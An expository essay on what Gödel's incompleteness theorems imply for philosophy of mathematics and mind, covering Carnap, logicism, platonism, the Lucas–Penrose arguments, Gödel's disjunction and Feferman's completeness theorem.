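Koellner gives an argument against Carnap that does not need a proof of consistency. Carnap treated the question of whether a theory is consistent as having a right answer that nobody can choose. But Gödel numbering lets us express the consistency of a theory T as a Π1 sentence of arithmetic, Con(T). So the truth of at least some arithmetical sentences is not a matter of choice.

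If PA is consistent, so is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), although the added axiom is false. If every consistent theory were equally legitimate, mathematicians could choose between this theory and PA plus Con(PA) for convenience. But adopting the false axiom would not produce a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

Carnap's own definitions also treat the two theories differently. If PA is consistent, it proves, for each number, that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The ω-rule then implies that no number does, which contradicts the extra axiom of the second theory. Every sentence therefore follows from that theory in Carnap's wider sense. Carnap described a similar case, a theory that proves every instance of Fermat's Last Theorem but has the negation of the theorem as an axiom.

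Many scholars think Carnap was making a proposal, not defending a thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this view, and Koellner thinks the evidence favours it. In 1939 Carnap suggested treating mathematics as "an instrument of deduction" for science, so that many disputes become questions of "technical expedience". If so, Gödel's argument cannot refute him, but Koellner replies that Carnap gave no good reason to adopt the proposal for Π1 sentences, which people ordinarily consider true or false.

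Koellner's argument is stronger than Gödel's but has a narrower conclusion. It shows that if consistency is a matter of fact, so is the truth of Π1 sentences, which concern what particular calculations would give. It does not show that the continuum hypothesis has an answer or that infinite sets exist. Gödel added that a proof of consistency needs abstract concepts such as "infinite set". That requirement is about how people could know that a theory is consistent, and Carnap could accept the fact of consistency without accepting infinite sets.

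### Logicism

Logicism is the view that mathematics is part of logic. Gottlob Frege and Russell defended it by defining numbers in logical terms and deriving arithmetic from what they regarded as logical axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leon Henkin and Alan Musgrave argue that Gödel's theorems refute logicism, while Robert Sternfeld and Francisco Rodríguez-Consuegra disagree.

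The first incompleteness theorem refutes logicism if logicism claims that a single effectively axiomatised theory of logic proves every arithmetical truth and no falsehood. If logicism claims only that logical axioms are enough for the theorems that mathematicians actually prove, incompleteness is no objection. Critics of that weaker claim usually ask whether the axioms belong to logic. *Principia Mathematica*, for example, needs an axiom stating that there are infinitely many objects.

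A logicist can also use second-order logic, where every arithmetical truth follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but no mechanical rules of proof capture this sense of "follows". To keep the claim that arithmetic is logic, the logicist must then give up the idea that people can always check by rule what follows logically.

### Whether arithmetic is analytic

Philosophers often call a sentence analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, as "all bachelors are unmarried" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hilary Putnam's argument that, on one natural understanding of "analytic", Gödel's theorems imply that some mathematical truths are not analytic. W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian draw the related conclusion that the truths of elementary number theory presumably cannot all be derived from self-evident truths by self-evident steps.

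Both arguments need the extra premise that an algorithm can recognise the starting points and the steps of a derivation. Without it, the first theorem does not apply to the sentences derivable from meanings or from self-evident truths. The premise is plausible if the starting points are a short list of definitions and axioms. It is less clear if they include everything that people could come to find self-evident, because someone who accepts PA may also find Con(PA) evident on reflection.

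Gödel distinguished two senses of "analytic" in his 1944 essay on Russell. In the first, a sentence is analytic if rules for replacing defined terms turn it into an instance of "a = a" in finitely many steps. Arithmetic is not analytic in this sense, because such rules would give an algorithm for deciding every arithmetical sentence, and no such algorithm exists. In the second, a sentence is analytic if it is true because of the meanings of its concepts, even if it cannot be reduced to an identity. Incompleteness is compatible with all of arithmetic being analytic in this second sense. Gödel believed that concepts exist objectively, so he did not regard truths about them as conventions.

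### Whether mathematical objects exist independently of us

Platonism is the view that numbers and sets exist independently of human thought. A popular argument for it starts from the first theorem. Because arithmetical truth goes beyond what any suitable theory proves, the argument goes, people did not create it by adopting axioms, so it must describe something that was already there.

The first part of this argument works against anyone who identifies truth with provability in a particular theory, as Wittgenstein seemed to, but the last step does not follow. Dummett, for instance, held that truth can depend on an open-ended mathematical practice that no theory fully describes. Someone could also accept that every Π1 sentence is true or false because it concerns what calculations would give, without believing that numbers exist as objects.

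Gödel's proof does not assume platonism. Some members of the Vienna Circle were suspicious even of the notion of truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Gödel worked hard to keep it out of his proof for that reason. He instead assumed a condition only about what a theory proves, so people who do not believe in mathematical objects can accept every step.

Rebecca Goldstein gives a more dramatic account in her 2005 book *Incompleteness*, in which Gödel was a platonist from his student days and wanted a mathematical result to support his philosophy. Late in life Gödel did say that he had held such views since about 1925. Feferman, who criticised the book in a 2006 review, has elsewhere pointed to a 1933 lecture in which Gödel said that the platonism behind the axioms of set theory "cannot satisfy any critical mind". Raatikainen's account also counts against Goldstein's,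 since he says Gödel found incompleteness while trying to advance Hilbert's programme.

Gödel was more careful than many of his popularisers about what the theorems establish. At the end of a 1951 lecture defending platonism, he denied that his arguments "amount to a real proof" of it. He claimed at most to have disproved the view that mathematics consists only of conventions about symbols and their consequences. He also thought he had given strong arguments against the wider view that mathematics is our own creation. The replies to his paper on Carnap suggest that his claim to have disproved the conventionalist view was too strong.

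Gödel's treatment of the continuum hypothesis shows how much his platonism added to his theorems. Kennedy reports that in 1947 he expected the hypothesis to be independent of the axioms of set theory but thought it would still be meaningful to ask whether it was true. He thought the independence proofs for the parallel postulate had left no such question. Carnap could have treated both cases as choices between systems. Gödel distinguished them because he believed that the axioms of set theory describe a definite reality, a claim that neither incompleteness theorem implies.

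## Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines

Gödel admitted that his theorems did not prove his view of mathematical objects, but others have drawn bolder conclusions from them about the mind. Mechanism is the view that a Turing machine could do anything the human mind can do, at least in mathematics. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the first incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has defended related arguments since 1989. Most logicians and philosophers think all these arguments fail, though they took longer to explain what is wrong with the best one.

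### Lucas's argument

Ernest Nagel and James Newman published a similar argument in 1956, in a popular account of Gödel's proof. The best-known version, in Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), has four premises.

1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. The arithmetical sentences it can produce are therefore the theorems of some effectively axiomatised theory T.
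2. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G.
3. People can see that G is true.
4. A machine that matched the human mind would have to be consistent and able to do arithmetic.

Lucas concludes that no machine matches the human mind. The first premise also covers machines that choose at random between permitted steps, because T can include everything that any choice would produce.

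A mechanist could build G into a second machine as an axiom, but that machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas adds that programming a machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever would not help the mechanist. A finite rule generates all these axioms, so the first theorem applies to the enlarged theory too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

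### Turing's answer

Alan Turing considered this kind of objection in 1950, in the paper that proposed testing machines by whether they can pass for human in conversation. He agreed that any particular machine will fail on some questions, but pointed out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He wrote that a person who finds a question one machine gets wrong has scored a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once. In a 1947 lecture he had said that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes.

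Lucas replied that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. If every machine fails at something that people can do, no machine is equivalent to a mind, even if another machine could do that thing. In a retrospective, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) said he wrote the original paper in the wake of Turing's. He used Gödel's theorem because it raises questions about truth, although Turing's is easier to prove and applies directly to machines.

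His reply deals with the "petty triumph" but not with Turing's point that people may have limits of the same kind. C. H. Whiteley illustrated that point in his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), where he said Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true and everyone else can say so, but this does not show that they have a mental power he lacks.

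### Putnam's objection

Hilary Putnam attacked the third premise in 1960, in reply to Nagel and Newman. Gödel's argument shows only that if T is consistent, then G is true, and T itself proves this conditional if it contains PA. To go further than T, a person has to know that T is consistent. Stern makes the same objection to Lucas in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows that anyone who could judge the consistency of every theory could settle every Π1 sentence, including every statement that a given program never halts. Suppose we add a Π1 sentence S to PA as an axiom. If S is true, the new theory is consistent because all its axioms are true. If S is false, a finite calculation refutes it, so the new theory is inconsistent. Turing proved that no program can settle every statement about halting. Assuming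 at the outset that people can do so therefore assumes Lucas's conclusion, that people are not machines.

Koellner's example of S was the Riemann hypothesis. In 2018 nobody knew whether PA plus the hypothesis was consistent, and the Lean proof of 2026 showed that it is.

### How well people judge consistency

Frege worked for decades to derive arithmetic from logical axioms. In June 1902, while the second volume of this work was with the printer, Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Frege added an appendix with a weaker version of the axiom at fault. Logicians later showed that the weaker version implies there is at most one object, so it cannot serve as a basis for arithmetic.

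Church published a logic in 1932, found a contradiction in it, and revised it in 1933. Kleene and Rosser then proved the revised version inconsistent too.

In the late 1960s the American logician William Reinhardt proposed an axiom about extremely large infinite sets. It states, roughly, that one can map the universe of all sets into itself in a way that moves some sets but preserves every statement about them. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that this axiom contradicts ZFC.

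Frege, Church and Reinhardt were experts who had chosen these axioms themselves and thought about them carefully. Lucas's argument requires people to judge the consistency of a theory that matches what a human mind can prove, which could be far more complicated. Specialists can still have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent without having a general ability to recognise consistency.

### Lucas on human inconsistency

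Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would not limit such a machine, because an inconsistent theory proves even its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas a machine built on an inconsistent theory would assert anything. A rule could hide the machine's contradictions, for example by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. But Lucas thinks it is irrational to accept a form of argument only when its result is convenient, and that people don't reason this way. He also holds that the second theorem rules out only formal proofs of consistency within a system, so a person can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds. He adds that people can decide to be consistent, by resolving to withdraw one half of any contradiction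 they find.

That resolution does not guarantee that a person's beliefs are consistent now. Frege quickly gave up his axiom once he saw the contradiction, but he had relied on it for years. A program can also follow a policy of withdrawing whatever leads to a contradiction. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture and drops them if they produce a contradiction.

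Lucas objected, correctly, that Rogers's machine might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence, which is false but need not ever lead to a contradiction. He also objected that if the machine follows definite rules, Gödel's method will still produce a sentence that it cannot assert. This is too quick, because the first theorem concerns theories whose theorems a program can list, and a machine that may withdraw any assertion never produces a final list. Suppose that PA is consistent and that the machine goes through all arithmetical sentences in order, switching from a sentence to its negation whenever a contradiction turns up. Its choice for each sentence eventually stops changing, and the final choices form a complete and consistent extension of PA. By Tarski's theorem some of the chosen sentences are false, and in general nobody can tell whether a given choice is final. The machine is therefore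 fallible and corrects itself, as people do in Lucas's description.

### Being a machine without knowing which

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what Lucas's argument does prove. Suppose T proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that I can prove, and I can prove that all of T's theorems are true. Then I can prove Con(T). But T does not prove Con(T), so it does not prove everything I can prove, which contradicts the first assumption.

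If I am a machine, I cannot prove the soundness of the theory that proves exactly what I can prove, so I cannot know both which machine I am and that my methods are reliable. But I may still be a machine. Koellner reports that Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later proved a formal version of this, in which an ideal mind can even know that it is some machine without knowing which one.

People often know that something exists without being able to identify it. For example, a quick test can show that a number of several hundred digits is not prime without revealing any of its factors.

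Lucas's replies, beginning in 1968, rest on the game in his original paper, where the mechanist had to specify a definite machine and stick to it. Lucas now also asked whether the machine is consistent. If it is inconsistent, it is not a model of the mind. If the mechanist says it is consistent, Lucas can conclude from that answer that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

But the machine can use this information too. If Con(T) is added to its axioms, it proves G, as Lucas does. Lucas would say that the new axiom makes it a different machine, whereas a conscious being can reflect on itself and remain the same. This is a claim about consciousness that the incompleteness theorems do not support. Lucas acknowledged in 1961 that his thesis was becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis" than of mathematical discovery. He also wrote that if an artefact did answer the Gödel question correctly,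 it would by definition not be a machine.

The mechanist also does not have to name a specific machine for Lucas to refute. Mechanism claims only that some machine matches the mind, and Lucas's method refutes only the claim that a particular machine does so and is known to be consistent.

### Penrose on knowably sound methods

Penrose first published his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and expanded it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He considers the methods of proof that mathematicians can in principle recognise as correct, not any individual's performance. He concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

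Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion, which is close to Benacerraf's. The remaining question is whether mathematicians could be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose thinks they could not, because the algorithm would consist of axioms and rules they rely on, and they would find each one obviously correct and so could see that the whole was sound.

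Chalmers objects that an algorithm matching the mind need not look like this. It could be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a sentence and eventually outputs "yes". A theorem by William Craig turns any list of sentences that a program can generate into a theory with recognisable axioms, for instance by replacing the nth sentence with n copies of it joined by "and". But such axioms may be no easier to judge than the brain simulation. People could discover by studying brains that their own minds match a certain theory, but this would not be a contradiction, because they would be using information from outside that theory.

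Penrose (1996) replied that such an unfathomable algorithm is possible but far-fetched. It would have to give correct answers to questions that ZFC does not settle, and such questions did not affect our ancestors' survival. He finds it more plausible that evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which no computation can reproduce. He accepts that mathematicians make errors but says they can correct them by comparing their arguments with an ideal standard. But the argument from evolution no longer relies on Gödel's theorem. A mechanist can agree that evolution favoured a general ability to understand and hold that this ability is computational.

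### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect a theory and see that it is consistent. Most early reviewers overlooked it. Let F be a theory, and let "I am F" mean that F proves exactly what people can in principle prove. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Since "I am F" is true by assumption, F′ is also sound.
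3. F′ is therefore consistent, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove the statement "if I am F, then G(F′)". I have proved it without knowing whether I am F.
5. If I am F, then F proves everything I can prove, including that statement. F′ also has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
6. Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same argument works for any F.

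Chalmers states the argument with the assumption "I know that I am F". On that version, a person could be a machine but could never discover which one, even by experiment. Penrose replies that his version assumes only "I am F" and so rules out every theory that anyone can specify.

Lucas's argument requires knowing that a particular theory is consistent, but Penrose derives the soundness of F from the assumption that F matches human reasoning. Chalmers thought this avoided the obvious flaws of earlier arguments and that nobody had an immediate refutation.

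### The principles behind it

The argument uses two principles about human provability. One is that whatever people can prove is true, which gives step 2. The other is that once we have proved a sentence, we may conclude that people can prove it, which step 5 needs. Stern recalls that John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these principles are inconsistent with each other, though both sound harmless.

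The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence D equivalent to "people cannot prove D". If people can prove D, then D is true, so people cannot prove it, which is a contradiction. So people cannot prove D. This conclusion is equivalent to D, so we have proved D, and by the second principle people can prove it, which is again a contradiction. The proof does not use the assumption that people are machines.

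Chalmers, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, derived a contradiction from a weaker assumption, that a reasoner asserts its own consistency. He took the derivability conditions D1 to D3, which are used to prove the second theorem, and replaced "provable in T" with "believed by the reasoner". The proof never uses the fact that a program can check provability in T, so any reasoner that knows arithmetic, satisfies the three conditions and asserts its own consistency is inconsistent, whether or not it is a machine. He concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may be sound but cannot know this with the complete certainty Penrose's argument requires.

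Other logicians have looked for a way to keep the argument while avoiding the paradox. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* (2003), Stewart Shapiro writes that Penrose seems to need predicates for truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, including sentences containing those predicates, and that this makes his premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on such predicates either break a step of the argument or need assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström also judged the argument inconclusive, but remarked that it is less clear exactly why.

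Stern reconstructed the argument line by line with a separate truth predicate. The reconstruction requires that any sentence implies its own truth, that "B" is true whenever "A" and "if A then B" are true, and that truth behaves normally for arithmetic. These principles are again inconsistent, because they allow a version of the liar paradox. Limiting them to sentences that do not contain the truth predicate still leaves a contradiction, which then comes from the predicate for human provability.

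In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) tested Penrose's argument in DTK, a consistent theory that extends a theory of truth by Solomon Feferman. DTK's rules for truth and provability apply only to sentences that the theory classes as determinate. Koellner found that the argument is invalid in DTK, and that DTK neither proves nor refutes the claim that the mind is not a machine.

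Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, argue that interpreting the relevant formulas as arithmetical can repair the two steps Koellner rejected. The repaired argument shows that a theory proving every arithmetical truth people can know would miss at least one non-arithmetical truth that people know, but it does not rule out such a theory.

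Stern also found another argument against mechanism that is valid in some consistent theories of truth. Let L be a liar sentence. In these theories a disjunction is true only if one of its parts is true, and neither L nor "not L" is, so "L or not L" is not true. Whatever people can prove is true, so people cannot prove "L or not L". Every theory with the standard rules of logic proves it, so the mind does not match any such theory. Stern calls the argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of these theories of truth. It also doesn't support Lucas or Penrose, who think that minds can prove more than machines, because the mind in this argument differs from a machine only in being unable to prove a simple law of logic.

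### Penrose's defence

Penrose answered Chalmers by restricting the kinds of sentence a reasoner asserts. He describes a reasoner that asserts exactly the true Π1 sentences. It may think privately that all its assertions are true, but this thought is not a Π1 sentence, so the reasoner does not assert it. The sentence that Chalmers used to derive the contradiction is not a Π1 sentence either. A reasoner can therefore trust itself without contradiction, as long as its assertions are limited.

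Penrose is right about this reasoner, but step 5 requires F to prove "if I am F, then G(F′)". That is not a Π1 sentence, because "I am F" is a claim about what people can prove. If we assume only that F proves the same Π1 sentences as people, we have no reason to expect F to prove this one, and the contradiction does not follow. Stern makes the same objection to limiting the principles to arithmetical sentences.

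In his review, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), Feferman pointed out several technical errors in other parts of the book. Penrose had treated a condition stronger than consistency as a Π1 sentence, and he had used "sound" in two senses, sometimes for Π1 sentences only and sometimes more widely. Penrose accepted the corrections but said they did not affect his main reasoning, and he regretted that Feferman had not discussed the "I am F" argument. He defended that argument again in a 2006 lecture, which he published in 2011.

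### What recent AI shows

Lucas wrote in 1961 that machines would outdo people in many ways. He claimed only that each consistent machine would miss at least one truth, which does not imply that machines will be bad at mathematics. Penrose made stronger predictions. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the robot in his book. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would, at least in most cases, eventually expose a computer's lack of understanding.

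The prediction about dialogue was wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, says that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that they can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people. Nobody had to build in self-reference or any special insight into Gödel sentences. According to Aaronson, these abilities came from the same training on text that taught the systems about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

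This also weakens Penrose's argument from evolution, since a computational process can acquire mathematical abilities that nobody specifically designed. Penrose could reply that the systems learned from text written by people who understood mathematics, help that evolution did not have.

Alpöge found a proof of the long-open Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Gödel's theorem never ruled out such a proof. The hypothesis is a theorem of Lean's logic, so a simple program that listed all possible Lean proofs would eventually have proved it, though not in any realistic amount of time. The success therefore does not refute the claim that some truths are beyond each machine. It does count against the idea that finding a difficult proof takes an insight no computation can supply, though less strongly than if Claude had worked alone.

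The Gödel sentence for a current AI system depends on which of its outputs count. A language model sometimes contradicts itself, so the theory containing everything it might assert is inconsistent and proves its own Gödel sentence. If only proofs accepted by the proof checker Lean count, the theory is Lean's logic, which does not prove its own Gödel sentence if it is consistent. The model can still argue informally that this sentence is true, on the grounds that Lean's logic is probably consistent, and people can do no better.

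Penrose argued that AI developers who knew how they had built a robot mathematician could construct the theory that matches it. Developers of current models know the training method and every number in the finished network, but they still have to test the model or check its proofs to find out whether its mathematics is reliable. A person can therefore have a complete description of a program and not know whether it is sound, as Chalmers argued.

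None of this proves that human minds are computational, because two things can give the same answers in different ways. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had argued that observation could not prove that minds are non-computational either, because a person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime and some program would produce exactly those answers. Penrose replied that by this standard nobody could infer a law of physics from finitely many measurements. His reply is fair, but it means his theory has to be judged by its predictions, and its prediction about conversation failed. Aaronson still allows that Penrose could be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics.

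## Gödel's own conclusion about minds and unsolvable problems

Ten years before Lucas's paper, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion about minds and machines than Lucas or Penrose did. On 26 December 1951 he gave the Gibbs Lecture, an invited address to the American Mathematical Society, at Brown University. He argued that either the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some arithmetical problems are absolutely undecidable, or both. An absolutely undecidable problem is one that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He never published the lecture, which appeared in 1995.

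### The proof of the disjunction

The proof assumes that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical sentences that people can in principle prove. It then shows that some arithmetical sentence is absolutely undecidable, meaning that people can neither prove nor disprove it, even in principle.

1. Suppose that some Turing machine lists exactly the sentences in K. These sentences are then the theorems of an effectively axiomatised theory T.
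2. People can prove the axioms of PA, so T contains PA.
3. People can prove only true sentences, so T is sound and therefore consistent.
4. By the second theorem, T does not prove Con(T). T does not refute Con(T) either, because Con(T) is true and T is sound.
5. T proves exactly what people can prove. So people can neither prove nor refute Con(T), which makes it absolutely undecidable.

Step 3 assumes more than the conclusion needs. Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, uses the weaker assumption that the human mind is consistent. This is enough if Rosser's sentence replaces Con(T), because a consistent T neither proves nor refutes Rosser's sentence.

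The proof of Gödel's disjunction avoids the main objection to Lucas's argument because it requires only that a machine's theory is consistent. Lucas also needed someone to see that it is consistent.

However, the proof gives no example of an absolutely undecidable sentence, because nobody knows which theory T is. Nobody could ever prove that a particular Π1 sentence is absolutely undecidable, because, as with the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that people cannot refute the sentence would also prove the sentence.

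### What "the human mind" has to mean

The proof treats K as a single fixed, infinite set, although no mathematician proves infinitely many sentences. Feferman, partly following Stewart Shapiro, asks whose abilities K describes. K could contain what one mathematician could prove in principle, or what all mathematicians could ever prove together, but the human race will probably die out. K also has to include sentences of any length, and Koellner notes that most truths of pure logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

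Without these idealisations, the disjunction is true but uninteresting. If K contained only the sentences that people will actually prove, it would be finite, and a simple machine could list it. Some sentences would be out of reach merely because they are too long.

Idealising can also create the difference between minds and machines that the argument is about. Consider a program that marks every program "never halts" and changes the mark to "halts" if it sees that program stop. Each mark changes at most once, and the final marks are all correct. An idealised version of this program, credited with its final marks, surpasses every machine, because no program can decide halting. An idealised person who has corrected every mistake might surpass every machine in the same way, even if actual people were machines. *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) raises this problem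 and responds by generalising the incompleteness theorems to machines that may withdraw their assertions.

### Why Gödel believed that minds surpass machines

Gödel was convinced that no machine matches the mind and that no mathematical problem is absolutely undecidable. According to Koellner, he did not think he could prove either claim.

Part of his reason was that people can always move to a stronger theory. In a manuscript from the 1930s he wrote that his independent sentences were "not at all absolutely undecidable". Adding variables for sets of numbers, as his 1931 footnote suggested, gives second-order arithmetic, which proves Con(PA). Adding variables for sets of those sets gives a theory that proves second-order arithmetic consistent, and so on up to set theory.

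By 1951 Gödel saw that this does not refute mechanism. It shows only that nobody can recognise a particular theory as correct and also know that it contains everything people can prove, a point Benacerraf made in print in 1967. Gödel said that if the mind were a machine, it could not fully understand how it works, and people would mistake that inability for the mind's "boundlessness or inexhaustibility".

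His other reasons were philosophical. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that he thought minds differ from machines because people can find new axioms and develop new theories. In a 1972 note he objected that Turing had treated the mind as fixed, whereas people understand abstract concepts more precisely as they use them. He admitted that nobody yet understood this process well enough to describe it as a definite procedure. A mechanist can reply that a program can also change as it learns, as long as fixed rules govern the changes.

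Gödel's case against absolutely undecidable problems was weaker. The philosopher Hao Wang, who recorded his conversations with Gödel, reports that Gödel sided with Hilbert in rejecting them. Gödel thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer while insisting that only reason could answer them. This view expresses confidence in reason, and the incompleteness theorems neither support nor contradict it.

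Gödel also told Wang that a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would yield "a clear proof that mind is not machine". Logicians now have several consistent theories of such concepts. One of them is Koellner's system DTK, in which he tested Penrose's argument, and it does not prove that the mind is not a machine.

Gödel thought that either half of the disjunction would count against materialism. If minds surpass machines, he argued, the mind is more than the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. If some problems are absolutely undecidable, mathematics is not our creation, because a creator knows every property of what he creates. The claim about creators is false, since people often write programs without knowing whether the programs will ever stop. Gödel conceded in a footnote that physiology might one day show with "empirical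 certainty" that the brain is a Turing machine and explains all mental phenomena. This possibility, which Feferman calls the mechanist's "empirical defense", is consistent with the incompleteness theorems because evidence from physiology is not a mathematical proof.

### Adding consistency statements without end

Gödel's picture of ever stronger theories raises the question of whether a long enough sequence of them would settle everything. Turing studied such a sequence in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Let PA₁ be PA plus Con(PA), let PA₂ be PA₁ plus Con(PA₁), and so on. Combining the axioms of all these theories gives PA_ω, and adding Con(PA_ω) gives PA_(ω+1). The process continues through the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite and also appear in the proof of Goodstein's theorem.

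Turing knew that no mechanical method could prove every arithmetical truth. He hoped that a machine could do all of mathematics except for one kind of judgement: recognising that a given description really describes an ordinal. He also hoped to measure a theorem's depth by how far along the sequence of logical systems its proof lies.

His own completeness result defeated that second hope. He showed that for every true Π1 sentence, there is a way of describing the ordinal ω + 1 such that the theory at that stage proves the sentence. The description matters because Con(PA_ω) must refer to the axioms of PA_ω through a program that lists them, and different programs can list the same axioms but give consistency statements that PA cannot prove equivalent.

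Goldbach's conjecture shows how this works, in a simplified form that changes the list of axioms directly and not the description of the ordinal.

1. Write a program that lists the axioms of PA_ω and, as it goes, checks the even numbers above 2 one by one. If it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.
2. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA_ω.
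3. If the conjecture is false, the program lists an inconsistent theory. PA can prove this conditional statement.
4. So PA proves "if the theory this program lists is consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is true".
5. The next theory in the sequence adds the statement that the listed theory is consistent, so it proves the conjecture.

This proof would not persuade anyone who doubted the conjecture, because a person must already know that every even number passes the test to know that the program lists PA_ω and not an inconsistent theory. Turing saw this problem and wrote that he had wanted large ordinals described simply, but had obtained small ones described in a complex and artificial way.

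No single description works for every sentence either. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that such a description would give a consistent, effectively axiomatised extension of PA that proves every true Π1 sentence. That theory would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

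Turing's result covers only Π1 sentences. He conjectured that one could reach every arithmetical truth by adding, at each step, all the sentences of the form "if T proves A, then A", where T is the theory built so far. In 1962 Feferman refuted this conjecture but showed that it is enough to add the slightly stronger sentences "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)" for each formula A(x). If PA is sound, every theory in a sequence built this way along a genuine ordinal is sound too. Feferman proved that for every true arithmetical sentence, some such sequence contains a theory that proves it, and he needed no ordinals above ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

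Pakhomov and his co-authors found the exact lengths needed when any ordering that a program can compute is allowed, provided PA proves it is linear. For example, a sequence of length ω + 1 is enough for any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, x, y and z pass a given test". Adding another "there is" and "for every" to the sentence raises the power of ω by one, so the next length is ω² + 1.

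Their proof also shows where the information comes from. Given an arithmetical sentence A, they construct a program that puts numbers in an order, not necessarily the usual one, that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when A is true. They then show that a sequence of theories along this order proves the principle of induction for it, and A follows from that principle. If A is true, the order represents an ordinal and the theories are sound, but if A is false, the theories prove a falsehood. Deciding whether to trust the sequence is therefore as hard as deciding whether A is true.

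Feferman also proved that there are single paths through the descriptions of ordinals along which every arithmetical truth becomes provable, but nobody could follow such a path by a rule. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such path can be defined even by a statement of the form "there is a set of numbers such that…" followed by an arithmetical condition. It adds that Feferman emphasised how little these results contribute to our knowledge of arithmetic.

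Wrigley (2022), in *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument*, argues that Gödel's optimism about solving every problem presupposes that an idealised mathematician can recognise every ordinal that a program can describe. By Feferman's theorem, anyone with this ability could prove every arithmetical truth. Wrigley shows that the converse also holds, so people have this ability if and only if no arithmetical sentence is absolutely undecidable. Gödel's faith in ever stronger theories is therefore not independent evidence that every problem has a solution. Wrigley thinks that absolutely undecidable sentences exist.

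### The disjunction as a formal theorem

In the 1980s William Reinhardt, whose axiom about large sets Kunen refuted, made Gödel's argument precise. He used a theory that Koellner calls EAT. It adds to PA Tarski's clauses for truth and an expression meaning "people can in principle prove that", with four principles:

- People can prove every truth of pure logic.
- If people can prove "if A, then B" and can prove A, they can prove B.
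- Whatever people can prove is true.
- If people can prove A, they can prove that they can prove A.

EAT also assumes that people can prove all of its axioms. The previous section showed that similar principles lead to a contradiction, because the diagonal lemma produces a sentence equivalent to "people cannot prove this sentence". EAT avoids this by treating "people can prove that" as a phrase that attaches to a sentence, like "not", rather than as a property of code numbers, so the lemma does not apply to it.

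Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He also showed that EAT refutes the claim that people can prove, of some particular machine, that it lists exactly what they can prove. The second argument is Benacerraf's, which assumes that people can prove the machine's theorems true. This assumption holds in EAT because people can prove there that whatever they can prove is true.

That refutation does not rule out the claim that people are some machine they cannot identify, and Reinhardt proved that this claim is consistent with EAT. He conjectured that EAT is even consistent with the claim that people can prove they are some machine. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000 with a much more difficult construction.

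| Claim | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Minds surpass every machine, or some arithmetical sentences are absolutely undecidable | provable |
| Minds surpass every machine | neither provable nor refutable |
| Some arithmetical sentences are absolutely undecidable | neither provable nor refutable |
| People can prove that they match some machine | neither provable nor refutable |
| People can prove of a particular machine that it matches them | refutable |

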